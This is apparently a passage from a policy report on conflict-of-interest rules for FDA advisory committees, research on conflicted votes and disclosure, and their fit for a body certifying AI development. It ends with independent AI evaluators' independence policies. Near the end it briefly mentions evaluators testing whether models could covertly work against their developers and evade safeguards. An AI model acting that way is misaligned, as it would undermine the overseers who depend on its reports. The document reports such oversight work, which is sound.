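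The reasonable person in the test knows the facts and isn't "unreasonable, uninformed, or overly zealous". If such a person would have doubts, the FDA can still authorise the member to take part when the government's interest in having her there outweighs them. The regulation lists six factors for this judgement:

- the nature of the relationship;
- the effect of the decision on the finances of the other person in the relationship;
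- the importance of the member's role and how much discretion she has;
- the sensitivity of the matter;
- the difficulty of finding another expert;
- any change to her duties that would reduce the concern, such as letting her join the discussion but not vote.

The draft guidance applies the factors to three hypothetical members. The first sits on the board of a non-profit that takes donations from the drug's maker. The FDA would be more willing to authorise her to take part if the non-profit had taken no position on the product or the meeting's topic. The second is a medical school dean whose university has an unrelated grant from the maker, and the third is a consultant whose contract with the maker ended four months earlier. In all three cases, the FDA would also consider whether other experts had worse conflicts.

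### What the public learns

Section 712 requires the FDA to publish on its website the type, nature and size of any financial interest it waives, with its reasons, at least 15 days before the meeting. If the agency learns of the interest less than 30 days before the meeting, it must publish this information as soon as it can, and no later than the day of the meeting. A committee member must agree to this disclosure to take part.

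The agency's guidance, FDA (2014), has a template with ranges for the size of a financial interest. The highest range is $25,001 to $50,000 for interests held by a member and her immediate family, and "over $300,000" for interests she has through an employer or a directorship. An official announces any waivers at the start of the meeting, and the statement goes into the public transcript. Each year the agency also reports to Congress how many people it contacted for each meeting, how many did not attend because of financial conflicts, and how many members needed waivers.

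The public learns much less about appearance issues. FDA officials told GAO that ethics regulations generally prohibit them from publishing details of the authorisations. A transcript could therefore show that one member owned a few thousand dollars in shares, but not that the agency had authorised another to take part whose close relative worked for the drug's maker.

The rules are lighter for speakers who are not committee members. The FDA can let an invited guest with a conflict speak without a formal waiver, provided that the guest acknowledges the conflict at the meeting. It only encourages members of the public to disclose their interests. At the opioid meetings GAO reviewed, 109 of the 137 public presentations included a disclosure statement. Most of these speakers reported no relevant interests, but some had travel or lodging paid for by the company whose drug was under review. An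 AI developer or a group campaigning for the ban could similarly pay for sympathetic witnesses to attend a certification hearing.

### A waiver from January 2025

GAO's report describes a waiver for a member of the committee on anaesthetic and pain-relief drugs, which met in January 2025 to consider an injection for leg pain caused by a slipped disc in the lower back. The member owned shares in two competing firms, worth between $25,000 and $50,000 in total. Because the decision could affect the value of those shares, section 208 disqualified the member unless the FDA granted a waiver.

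The FDA granted a waiver, citing both grounds in the statute. It determined that the member's expertise was necessary in the interest of public health, and that the shares were not substantial enough to be likely to affect the member's integrity. It also considered that the shares made up less than 5% of the member's investments other than real estate. The agency posted the waiver on December 23, 2024, 18 days before the meeting, and an official announced it when the meeting opened.

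The 5% comparison is a weak safeguard on its own because it lets richer members keep larger conflicting investments. A member whose holding of at least $25,000 is under 5% of their portfolio must have more than $500,000 invested. By the same measure, a member of the certifying body with $20 million in investments could keep almost $1 million in AI shares. A fixed dollar limit, which the FDA used to have, would prevent this.

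### How the rules have changed

From 1997 to 2007, committees on drugs and biological products such as vaccines had their own conflict-of-interest law. Members could not vote if they or their immediate family stood to gain financially. The health secretary could waive this rule when the committee needed a member's "essential expertise". According to the Congressional Research Service (2007), the secretary could not grant a waiver when the member's own scientific work was involved.

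In 2006 and 2007 the press reported that the committees were biased towards approving drugs and that many members had conflicts, as Williams (2009) recounts in *FDA Advisory Committee Conflict of Interest*. Congress responded with the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, which added section 712, applied its conflict rules to all the FDA's committees, and capped waivers. Under the version of section 712 then in the U.S. Code, the cap was based on the share of places at the FDA's 2007 meetings that had gone to members with waivers. The limit was 95% of that share in 2008 and fell each year to 75% of it in 2012. If the 2007 share was 20%, for example, the limit would have been 19% in 2008 and 15% in 2012.

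The agency went further than Congress required. In August 2008, it announced guidance to replace a document from 2000 that staff had found too complex to apply consistently (FDA, 2008). Under the guidance, a member generally could not take part if she, her spouse and her minor children had combined disqualifying interests of more than $50,000, however much the agency needed her expertise. Interests she had only through an employer didn't count towards the limit. GAO describes the guidance as a ten-step procedure for deciding whether a member had a conflict and whether the need for her expertise outweighed it.

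The stricter rules had a drawback. Williams cites a study of 16 committees, commissioned by the FDA from the consultancy Eastern Research Group, which found that highly qualified experts without conflicts were hard to assemble and that members with waivers appeared significantly more qualified than the rest. A body certifying AI development might therefore lose some of its best-qualified candidates if it excluded everyone with a conflict, although the finding doesn't show that members with waivers gave better advice.

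In 2012 Congress repealed the cap and the "essential expertise" requirement, leaving waivers subject only to the general tests in section 208. It also removed a requirement that the secretary review candidates' finances before appointing them, which was meant to avoid the need for waivers later. Two studies cited by GAO found that waivers on drug committees became less frequent between 1997 and 2011 or 2012, and associated the decline since late 2008 with the 2007 law. Waivers stayed uncommon after the repeal, so the cap can't be the only reason for the low numbers. From 2015 to 2024, between zero and almost 4% of meeting participants received waivers each year. The agency's guidance, which kept the $50,000 limit until 2019, may have helped.

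The FDA withdrew that guidance in 2019, saying it needed to reflect the 2012 changes, and has not replaced it. The 2012 law also ordered the agency to issue guidance on how it reviews interests that members disclose but that don't disqualify them. This second guidance was more than 13 years overdue by March 2026, though officials told GAO in July 2025 that a draft was under internal review. The holding in the January 2025 waiver was within the old $50,000 limit, but the public can't tell whether staff still apply that limit.

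In April 2025 the FDA's commissioner announced that the agency would remove industry representatives from its committees wherever the law allowed, to reduce perceived industry influence. Federal law still requires one on committees that review new drugs and biological products. These representatives have always been exempt from the conflict-of-interest rules because their job is to represent an interest. They don't vote on the opioid committees, so removing them would mainly change what members hear.

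### What GAO found

GAO counted 17 meetings of the opioid committees between June 2018 and May 2025. The FDA sent members 496 invitations to these meetings. In 15 cases, a member missed a meeting because of a potential financial conflict, either by choice or because the agency decided it. The FDA granted one waiver and seven appearance authorisations.

GAO compared these figures with those for the agency's other drug committees up to September 2024. The percentages below are shares of invitations.

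| Meetings | Number | Invitations | Recusals | Financial waivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opioid committees | 17 | 496 | 15 (3.0%) | 1 (0.2%) |
| Other drug committees | 107 | 2,566 | 123 (4.8%) | 51 (2.0%) |
| Cancer drug committee alone (included in the row above) | 26 | 673 | 57 (8.5%) | 24 (3.6%) |

The cancer committee had both the most recusals and the most waivers. One possible reason is that cancer specialists have more ties to drug companies and are harder to replace. The certifying body would probably face both problems too.

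The low totals may understate how many experts have conflicts, since they leave out anyone whom staff passed over because of a known tie and depend on members reporting their interests accurately. GAO didn't audit individual decisions or examine how the agency appoints members. Its main criticism was that the public can't see how the FDA identifies a financial conflict or decides who may take part despite one. GAO recommended that the agency set a date for the missing guidance, publish its current method in the meantime, and do the same for guest speakers. The Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, agreed.

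### Expert panels

In 2025 the FDA also held five meetings of what it calls expert panels. Its website describes them as roundtable discussions in which independent scientists review evidence, evaluate health risks and recommend regulatory action. FDA officials say the panels are not subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the law that governs outside committees advising federal agencies, although their work sounds much like that of an advisory committee. GAO left the panels out of its review.

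Section 712 applies only to committees under that Act, so the FDA doesn't have to publish panellists' interests 15 days ahead or include them in its annual report. Section 208 would still apply to panellists the government employs, but not to private guests. An agency that found its committees slow or uncooperative could get advice from a panel instead. The certifying body's founding law should prevent this by applying the conflict rules to anyone who gives the body a recommendation at its request, whatever the group is called.

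### How well would the rules fit a certifying body?

Section 208 covers decisions as well as advice, so it would apply to the body's members if the United States created the body as a federal agency. A body created by treaty would not be subject to such laws unless the countries involved wrote them.

The difference between deciding and advising would affect waivers most. Only advisory committee members can get a (b)(3) waiver, so a body that made its own decisions could not use one to admit someone it badly needed. Unless Congress created another kind of waiver, members could get one only under (b)(1), for interests too small to matter. That limit would be a good default, because FDA staff review the evidence themselves and can reject a committee's advice, while a certifying body's vote might be final, with nobody to correct the effect of a conflicted member.

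Appearance authorisations would be harder to settle, because the six factors would conflict. The shortage of AI experts would favour letting a member with ties take part. But the FDA gives some weight to the fact that its members only advise, and the certifying body would do more than advise. The FDA is also less likely to authorise someone when a matter is controversial, and few regulatory decisions would be more controversial than ending the ban.

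The main mismatch between these rules and an AI certification body is that the body's decision would affect every AI developer. Ethics regulations call matters that affect a whole class of people or companies "particular matters of general applicability". Section 208 covers these too, but an exemption weakens it. According to the Department of Health and Human Services, special government employees on advisory committees may take part in such matters even when their outside job gives them a disqualifying interest. The main condition is that the matter doesn't affect them or their employer differently from the rest of the class.

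If a government asked an advisory committee whether to end the ban, an AI developer's employee might be able to join the discussion without a waiver, because ending the ban would affect her employer along with all its competitors. The exemption covers interests that arise from a job, so it probably wouldn't extend to shares she bought herself. Opponents could argue, perhaps correctly, that the leading developer would benefit in a special way, but the government should not have to settle that argument for each member.

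The appearance test would not reliably keep her out either, because its list of covered relationships applies to matters involving specific parties, and an industry-wide decision might have none. A consultant who had worked for a developer a month earlier would then fall only under the catch-all provision, and the FDA notes in its draft guidance that general matters tend to raise fewer appearance issues. This makes sense for a labelling change that affects hundreds of drug makers a little, but much less sense when a few companies would gain most of the benefit.

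A company could argue that ending the ban isn't a particular matter. If a court agreed, section 208 would not apply to the decision. The FDA's 2014 guidance defines particular matters as those that focus on specific persons or on "a discrete and identifiable class". AI developers look like such a class, but the decision would also affect everyone who uses AI or competes with it for work. The body's founding law could avoid the problem by stating that certification counts as a particular matter and that every developer is a party to it.

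The "direct and predictable" test would also treat the two sides differently. Ending the ban would probably raise the value of a developer's shares, so its employee's financial interest is fairly easy to establish. A safety organisation's loss of donations is more speculative, so its employee might have no legal conflict even if her job depended on the ban. A statistician whose only tie was having signed a pause letter would have no financial interest or covered relationship to report. To ask both sides the same questions, the body will need its own definition of financial interest that includes a salary from an organisation with a stated position on the ban.

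The FDA screens members before each meeting and can bring in a temporary member when one steps aside. The certifying body might spend years preparing for a single decision, so a member who stepped aside just before the vote would already have helped shape the preparation. The body should therefore examine candidates' finances before appointing them, as the 2007 law required, and check again whenever their circumstances change. Public notice should also start at appointment, because 15 days would be little time to challenge a member's role in years of work.

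One older FDA rule would transfer well to the certifying body. Before 2007, the health secretary could not grant a waiver to a drug committee member whose own scientific work was involved, and the FDA's 2016 draft still states the general principle that members should not review their own work. An alignment researcher whose method formed part of the evidence could explain it to the certifying body and answer questions, but other people should decide whether it works.

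## Do conflicts of interest change votes, and does disclosure help?

In 2005 an FDA committee considered the risks of three COX-2 inhibitors, a type of painkiller. Members who had taken consulting fees from at least one of the drugs' makers cast 93% of their votes in the drugs' favour, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended withdrawing two of the three drugs. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie, Almeida and colleagues, 2006) recounts the case and examines whether the same pattern appears at ordinary meetings. It and later studies found much smaller differences, and researchers disagree about how much those differences matter.

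### Studies of FDA votes

Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that threatened to sue the FDA in 2001 for revealing too little about its advisers' finances. He and his colleagues studied the transcripts of all 221 drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one voting participant disclosed a conflict at 73% of the meetings, but members were recused in only 1% of their appearances.

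To test for an effect on votes, they compared members at the same meeting, so that a strong drug wouldn't make its supporters look biased. This excluded unanimous votes and meetings where nobody had a conflict, leaving 23 meetings. Members with any conflict were 10% more likely than their colleagues to vote for the drug (relative risk 1.10, 95% CI 1.03 to 1.17), and those with ties to a competitor were 20% more likely. Ties to the drug's own maker showed no clear effect, but only 11 meetings had usable data on them.

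The overall ratio reported by Lurie and colleagues compares individual members' votes, and their study found that removing every conflicted member would not have reversed the result of any meeting. They nevertheless described the ratio as a 10% greater likelihood that the meeting would favour the drug, and RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs, repeated that wording in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees*.

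*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used a much larger sample of 1,379 members and 15,739 votes from 379 drug meetings between 1997 and 2011. It separated members with ties only to the drug's maker (the sponsor) from those who also had ties to its competitors. Members with ties only to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting for it that members without ties had, which would raise a 50% chance of a yes vote to about 60%. For members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors, the odds were 1.16 times as high, a difference too small to distinguish from no effect.

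The effect was strongest among members who sat on advisory boards for the sponsor alone, whose odds of voting favourably were almost five times as high. The same researcher, now publishing as Genevieve Kanter, said at a conference panel that an advisory role or ownership stake raised the chance of a favourable vote from 50% to 85%, according to AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened*.

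Golec, Cooper and Choi (2013) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *FDA Advisory Committees: An Empirical Examination of Conflicts of Interest*, which covers 5,719 votes on 416 drugs and biological products from 1997 to 2012. Conflicted members voted for approval 64.9% of the time and other members 62.3%. The gap was no longer statistically significant after the researchers accounted for whether a member was an expert or represented consumers or patients. Removing all conflicted members would have changed 5 of 236 results between 1997 and 2007, three of them in the drug's favour. The researchers concluded that limits on conflicted experts probably do society more harm than good.

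The researchers had institutional ties of their own. The Searle Civil Justice Institute at George Mason University funded the study, and its overseers included in-house lawyers for Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline. The institute says its work doesn't necessarily reflect its overseers' opinions. Lurie's employer, by contrast, was campaigning for stricter rules. Each group's conclusion suited its institution, but their measurements are closer than their conclusions suggest.

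The Searle study also gives weaker evidence against Pham-Kanter's result than it first appears to. Its estimated odds ratio for sponsor ties was 1.23, and the reported p-value implies a 95% range of roughly 0.8 to 1.9, which includes her estimate of 1.49. It also combined two groups that she separated, members with ties only to the sponsor and members with ties to competitors as well. Among conflicted members since 2002, 89.1% had ties to a competitor and 24.5% had ties to the sponsor. Because these figures add up to 113.6%, more than half of the members with sponsor ties must also have had competitor ties, and Pham-Kanter found that members with both voted much like everyone else.

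Eastern Research Group, the consultancy that studied committee members' expertise for the FDA, also extended Lurie's analysis. It added committees on medical devices and biological products to his original data, extended the period to early 2008, and found no statistically significant link between sponsor ties and favourable votes.

In *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, Cooper and Golec (2019) found a weak link between conflicts and votes for approval when they used the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. Surprisingly, under a broader definition, conflicted members were significantly less likely to vote for approval. They also found that members' average expertise dropped sharply after the 2007 law limited waivers, while votes for approval became more common. If the certifying body excluded everyone with ties, it might therefore end up with a less expert panel that was easier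 to persuade.

That last finding needs some caution, because the 2007 law changed more than the committees' membership. It also required the FDA to send every drug with a new active ingredient to a committee or explain why it hadn't. The committees cast about twice as many votes in 2008 as in a typical earlier year, and the additional drugs may have been easier to approve.

### Influence or selection

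None of these studies can show that money changed a member's mind. Drug companies often choose consultants who already think well of their products, and those people might have voted for the drug without the fee. Lurie and colleagues suggest that a conflict may simply indicate a favourable attitude to industry. This would explain why members with ties to a competitor were more likely to support the drug, even though a rival's success would normally hurt them financially.

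The FDA's screening could also bias results in the opposite direction by hiding a real effect. If staff exclude the members with the most serious sponsor ties, those who remain are the ones staff considered least likely to be influenced. A study of their votes would underestimate how much conflicts would change votes without screening.

Expertise complicates the comparison further, since companies also want to hire the best specialists. A conflicted member who votes for more drugs than her colleagues do may be biased, or she may be better at recognising a drug that works. The Searle study acknowledges that researchers need an independent measure of the correct vote to tell the difference. *Experts and Financial Ties*, a conference paper, tries to separate skill from bias with a statistical model that estimates both for each member, using data on qualifications, publications and company payments.

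The clearest test of whether conflicts of interest change votes would be to assign payments at random, as economists did with the pay of pollution auditors in India. Nobody has done this with FDA committee members, and it would be hard to arrange.

If a candidate's shares influence her judgement, selling them should help. But if she bought them because she already believed that the company's technology was safe, she will still believe it after the sale. A certifying body should require the sale in either case, because the shares may be influencing her, but it should also ask what evidence would change her mind.

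The Searle study found that a member's role predicted votes better than financial ties did. Among members voting on the same drug, consumer representatives had a little over half the experts' odds of voting for approval, while patient representatives had more than twice the experts' odds. Patients may have more reason to want a new treatment, and consumer groups often criticise the drug industry. The certifying body could expect similar differences if it reserved seats for AI developers or for groups that support the ban, even if nobody in those seats owned shares.

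Consumer representatives with conflicts also supported drugs more often than those without, by 13 percentage points, and patient representatives with conflicts did so by 17.5 points. These gaps are based on only about 40 votes by conflicted representatives, so they could easily be due to chance. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) argue in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that the FDA has paid less attention to these members' ties than to those of its scientists. A patient representative may take no money from a drug company but be active in a charity that does.

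### Payments after the vote

The FDA's disclosure form does not cover money that arrives after the vote. The journal Science (2018) tracked company payments to 107 doctors who voted on 28 drugs the FDA later approved. Over almost four years, 40 of them received more than $10,000 each in payments or research support from the makers of those drugs or from competitors, and seven received more than $1 million.

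The payments don't show that companies rewarded favourable votes. A cardiologist prominent enough to join an FDA committee is someone a drug company would want as a consultant, however she voted. But the prospect of later work can affect a member's judgement even if no company promises anything. Members who see former colleagues earning well from the industry may hesitate to antagonise it.

Members of a certifying body could also expect job offers from the industry, and their own votes would affect how large that industry became. Developers that had been barred from training advanced models would start hiring as soon as the ban ended. A member who voted to keep the ban might hope for a job at a safety organisation instead, although such organisations have less money to offer. A disclosure form completed before the vote would not list either prospect.

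### What disclosure can do

Disclosure is supposed to help because people who know about an adviser's interest can take it into account. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Volunteers guessed the value of coins in a jar seen briefly from a distance, and earned more for accurate guesses. Each received advice from another volunteer who had examined the jar closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. Only some of the guessers whose advisers gained from high guesses learned of that incentive.

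Advisers who gained from high guesses recommended higher figures, and those whose incentive was disclosed recommended higher figures still. Guessers who knew about the incentive discounted the advice, but by less than the advisers had inflated it, so they did worse than guessers who didn't know. Cain and his co-authors suggested that advisers might exaggerate more after disclosure to offset the discount they expected, and because they might feel less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned.

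Later experiments help show when disclosure works better. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted advice less after the adviser disclosed a conflict but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing could look like an accusation. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from someone else or when people could decide in private. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict. Advisers who would have to disclose a conflict often avoided having one, and their advice improved.

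The certifying body could apply both findings. An ethics officer should announce members' interests, as an official does at FDA meetings, so that colleagues don't have to respond to a personal confession. The body should also publish its disclosure rules before it seeks candidates, because some people may then sell shares or end a consultancy before applying.

The people in these experiments, however, could decide how much weight to give the advice they received. FDA staff can do this to some extent with a conflicted member's arguments. But if governments received a binding six-to-five vote from the certifying body and learned that one of the six owned AI shares, they could not correct for her interest without rejecting the result.

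In January 2002 the FDA began requiring members at product meetings to disclose the type and size of their conflicts and whether each involved the sponsor or a competitor. In Lurie's study, compliance rose to at least 94%, but the rates of conflict and recusal hardly changed. The rules did not require members to name the competitor, and the share of conflicts with a competitor named in the transcript fell from 54% to 1%. Members, or the staff who wrote the statements, apparently gave only the required details.

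Knowing that colleagues were aware of their conflicts may still have restrained some members. In the Searle study, permanent members with conflicts voted for approval 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.7% for permanent members without them. The gap was wider among temporary members (67.4% compared with 61.7%), who usually attended a single meeting. Golec and colleagues suggest that permanent members had reputations to protect over their four-year terms, though the difference between the two groups could also reflect how the FDA selects temporary members.

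A stronger argument for public disclosure is that it lets outsiders check the rules. Lurie and colleagues had to rely on transcripts because the FDA refused their request for members' disclosure forms. The agency also keeps appearance authorisations confidential, so for *Association of Appearance of Conflicts of Interest With Voting Behavior* (2017), Xu, Emenanjo and colleagues needed internal records to study how members with these authorisations voted. According to GAO, the FDA granted 201 such authorisations over 385 meetings between 2008 and 2014. If the certifying body kept similar ties secret, outsiders could not find out whether members with those ties voted differently.

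Conflicts among witnesses also matter. Of the 771 members of the public who spoke at the meetings Lurie's team studied, 37% disclosed a conflict, a higher rate than among committee members. Sponsors had paid for speakers' flights in 47 cases. In a more recent study by researchers at the hospital group Mass General Brigham, reported by PharmaVoice, 82% of public speakers supported approval, and those who reported a conflict were 11% more likely to do so. The researchers didn't measure whether the testimony affected the FDA's decisions. Still, disclosure alone wouldn't correct such a one-sided selection of witnesses.

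### How a small lean changes a panel's decision

A bias that is hard to detect in one member's votes can noticeably change a panel's decision. Suppose that 11 members vote independently on a weak case for ending the ban, and that each has a 40% chance of voting to certify. The chance that exactly *k* members vote to certify is C(11, *k*) × 0.4^*k* × 0.6^(11−*k*), where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of 11. Summing this for six or more votes gives about a 25% chance of a simple majority. The chance of at least eight votes is about 3%.

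Now suppose three members have an interest that raises their chance of voting to certify to 60%. The table gives the results for this panel and several others.

| Panel considering a weak case | Chance of at least 6 votes | Chance of at least 8 votes |
|---|---|---|
| All 11 members at 40% | 25% | 3% |
| Three members at 50%, the rest at 40% | 31% | 4% |
| One member at 77%, the rest at 40% | 32% | 4% |
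| Three members at 60%, the rest at 40% | 38% | 6% |
| All 11 members at 60% | 75% | 30% |

The second and third rows use Pham-Kanter's estimates. Her odds ratio of 1.49 for ties to the sponsor alone would raise a 40% chance to about 50%, while her ratio of 4.97 for seats on the sponsor's advisory board would raise it to about 77%. One member with an advisory role could affect the result about as much as three members with ordinary ties. This assumes that the ties caused the difference in votes, which the selection problem leaves uncertain, and that the odds ratios would carry over to AI.

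Requiring eight votes keeps the chance of certifying a weak case low, though three members who lean towards certifying still double it. The requirement also makes it harder to certify a strong case. If each member had a 60% chance of supporting a strong case, a simple majority would certify it 75% of the time and an eight-vote rule only 30%. If three of the members leaned towards refusal and had only a 40% chance of supporting it, those figures would fall to 62% and 18%. States that adopted a high threshold would need to be particularly careful about members with a reason to keep the ban.

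The assumption of independent votes is unrealistic because panel members listen to one another. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* analysed an FDA panel on heart devices from 1997 to 2005 and found that members who spoke later were significantly more likely to vote in the minority, so votes apparently depended on more than each member's private assessment. If all 11 members always followed the same lead, the weak case would pass 40% of the time under either rule, so the eight-vote threshold would give no extra protection.

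A conflicted member who influences her colleagues could also matter more than the table suggests. The Searle study notes that removing such members' votes after the meeting doesn't remove the effect of what they said. Chairs, who lead the discussion, made up 7% of the members in that study but about 12% of the conflicted members.

### Applying the findings to AI

The conflicts in the drug studies were much smaller than those a certifying body might face. Golec and colleagues estimated a typical consulting payment of about $5,000 and a typical shareholding of about $15,000. Nobody in their sample resembled a former AI employee who could gain hundreds of thousands of dollars from a certificate. Pham-Kanter's results for advisory boards suggest that closer ties have stronger effects, but no FDA study measures what happens when a member's wealth depends largely on one vote.

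The finding that ties to several companies did little harm is particularly unlikely to apply here. A drug's approval often hurts its competitors, so an adviser's ties to companies on both sides may partly cancel out. Ending a ban on AI development would usually help all the developers, so a researcher who consults for four of them would have four reasons to support it. A body that applied the drug evidence too literally might treat her as more balanced than a colleague with a single tie.

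The studies also provide the least evidence on decisions that affect an entire industry. Lurie and the Searle group examined votes only at meetings on specific products. Lurie found conflicts in 34% of voting participants' appearances at general meetings, compared with 23% at product meetings. The transcripts gave no details for 60% of the conflicts at general meetings, compared with 14% at product meetings. The FDA classified even the 2005 meeting on painkillers as general, so Lurie's analysis of votes would have excluded it even if it had fallen within the study period.

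Removing conflicted members rarely changed a result at the FDA, partly because many votes weren't close. In Lurie's sample, 34 of the 76 votes were unanimous. Experts are more likely to be divided over whether superintelligence can be built safely, and in a divided panel one or two votes can decide the result. The FDA can also overrule its committees. According to Joseph Daval, a lawyer who spoke on the same panel as Kanter, the agency declined to approve 67% of the drugs its committees voted against. If a certifying body's decision were final, no agency could correct a mistaken approval or refusal.

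There is also little evidence on people who would lose if the body certified. The FDA studies measure financial ties to companies. Their nearest equivalent to supporters of the ban are consumer representatives, whose role may explain why they vote more sceptically. Researchers haven't tested whether a salary from a group that opposes a product has the same effect as a salary from its maker. Until they do, the body has no empirical reason to assume that either kind of salary is harmless.

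A single decision on AI would not produce enough votes for researchers to detect a 10% difference between members with and without conflicts. The FDA studies covered hundreds of meetings and still reached different conclusions. But the certifying body would probably vote on many smaller questions first, such as whether a particular test was reliable or a technical condition had been met. If it published those votes alongside members' interests, outsiders could look for a pattern while there was still time to replace a member before the final decision.

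## What independence rules do AI evaluators follow today?

The closest existing equivalents to a certifying body are organisations outside the AI companies that test advanced models and review how the companies manage risk. A developer may change a model or postpone its release because of their findings, but these evaluators cannot stop developers from training or releasing models. NPR found that evaluators work without uniform rules and that the companies hold most of the power in the relationship. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a White House document pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The pledge is voluntary, so the meaning of "independent" depends mostly on the rules evaluators write for themselves and the contracts they can negotiate.

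### The AI Evaluator Forum's standard

The closest thing to a common rulebook is AEF-1, or Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations, a standard that the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. The Forum is a group of twelve research organisations. Transluce, a non-profit lab that studies how AI models behave, founded and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance*. The standard includes a checklist on which evaluators can report the conditions they worked under. Transluce, METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio were early adopters.

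Section 2.2 of AEF-1 prohibits the company whose system is being tested from exercising organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Section 2.3 requires the evaluator to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. Section 2.4 requires it to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, including any equity that a competitor holds in the evaluator. The checklist also includes a question on whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the provider or a direct competitor.

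AEF-1 therefore prohibits control by the company under test but relies on disclosure for these other ties. That may be enough for a published report, because readers who learn of a tie can examine the methods more closely or wait for another evaluator's results, but governments that received a yes or no from a certifying body could not do either.

After Bak-Coleman published his first post on evaluators' independence, people involved in the Forum pointed him to AEF-1 as an answer. He objected in a second post that the 19-page standard leaves out the large literature on conflicts of interest in other fields, and that almost all of its 39 references concern AI.

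The text supports Bak-Coleman's point about competitors. Section 2.2 restricts only the provider of the system being evaluated, so OpenAI could control an evaluator assessing Anthropic without breaching the rule. The evaluator would have to disclose any equity OpenAI held in it, as he acknowledges, but could still do the evaluation.

The standard's general wording covers family ties more broadly than its specific questions do. Bak-Coleman imagines an AI company founder who gives his shares to his sister, leaves to start an evaluation group and then assesses his old company. He argues that no specific question on the checklist would reveal this conflict. However, Section 2.4 has a general requirement that evaluators disclose potential conflicts, and an honest founder would see that his sister's shares count.

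The general disclosure requirement has had mixed results. METR disclosed its evaluator's job talks with Anthropic although the checklist question didn't require it, but Bak-Coleman found that the checklist for a report covering OpenAI omitted another METR contributor's recent employment there. Like the FDA's advisers, evaluators might disclose only what the rules require, so a certifying body's form should include explicit questions about siblings, close friends and former colleagues.

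### The September 2026 letter

The AI Evaluator Forum set out stricter conditions after several AI executives endorsed the idea of embedded evaluators. It published them in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people initially signed the letter as individuals, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

The letter has five conditions. First, evaluators should have full editorial control and disclose and mitigate their conflicts of interest. AI companies should not own or govern them or have other significant commercial business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings. Second, companies should use several evaluators with different expertise and let them explain where they disagree. Third, evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and speak directly to the company's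 board. Fourth, companies should not retaliate against unflattering conclusions, whether by suing or cutting off funding. Fifth, evaluators should have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The first condition largely closes the gap that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1, because it covers "frontier AI companies" in general and so would bar a competitor from owning or governing an evaluator. But the letter is not binding, and its signatories ask for such conditions to be "standardized, codified, and enforced".

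Some signatories would also benefit from what they signed, including the chief executive of Transluce and a member of METR's policy staff, whose organisations could get more work and influence if every company had to embed evaluators. Many others are academics with no evaluation group, and the conditions would restrict evaluators as well as companies. Still, if evaluators drafted the certifying body's rules, governments would need to check whether those rules gave evaluators a permanent role.

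### The policies of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce

Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, accepts company money, while METR refuses it. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay and says the group generally asks its clients for market rates. Apollo refuses payment that depends on an evaluation's outcome, and it won't take separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

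Transluce allows more kinds of funding but publishes more about them. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, updated in November 2026, lets it accept money from developers and their employees if the funder gets no editorial control and Transluce reports the share of its revenue that comes from these sources. In 2025, 38% of its revenue came from personal donations by OpenAI and Anthropic employees. Transluce counts donors as employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave, so that figure would exclude a donor who had resigned a month earlier but kept her shares.

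FAR.AI, another non-profit that researches AI safety, limits its income from for-profit AI developers to 10% of its annual revenue, according to *We are committed to transparency*.

The rules on individual staff are more alike. Apollo recuses anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating it. Transluce recuses anyone who works for the developer or has a significant financial interest in it, directly or through a spouse or equivalent partner, or a dependant. Transluce staff, board members and supervised contractors who carry out or oversee the evaluation must report other potential conflicts, and Transluce can then recuse them or scrutinise their work more closely. METR relies instead on its "reasonable person" test.

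Transluce's and Apollo's recusal rules concern the developer under evaluation, so an employee with Anthropic shares could still work on a review of OpenAI. Transluce's general duty to report conflicts might require her to disclose the shares, but it wouldn't automatically exclude her. This is workable for groups that assess one company at a time. In a certifying body, the same rule would exclude her from deciding whether AI development may resume, because that decision would also affect Anthropic.

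Apollo's policy also predates a change in the organisation's legal form. In January 2026 Apollo announced that it would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose founding documents commit it to a social purpose. The policy would prevent a client such as OpenAI from investing in the new company. An investment fund that owned OpenAI shares could apparently still invest, because Apollo doesn't evaluate the fund.

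The published rules of Apollo and Transluce cover money and employment. They don't restrict evaluators for having called for an AI pause or dismissed the idea. Such opinions are less of a concern for an evaluator reporting how often a model lies than for a panel deciding whether superintelligence can be safe, because another group can repeat the evaluator's test.

### OpenAI's November 2026 pilot

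On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company as embedded assessors. OpenAI linked the programme to its pledge at the White House, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. Each group has a defined task:

- Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
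- METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run. A second METR assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models, depends on agreement about its scope.
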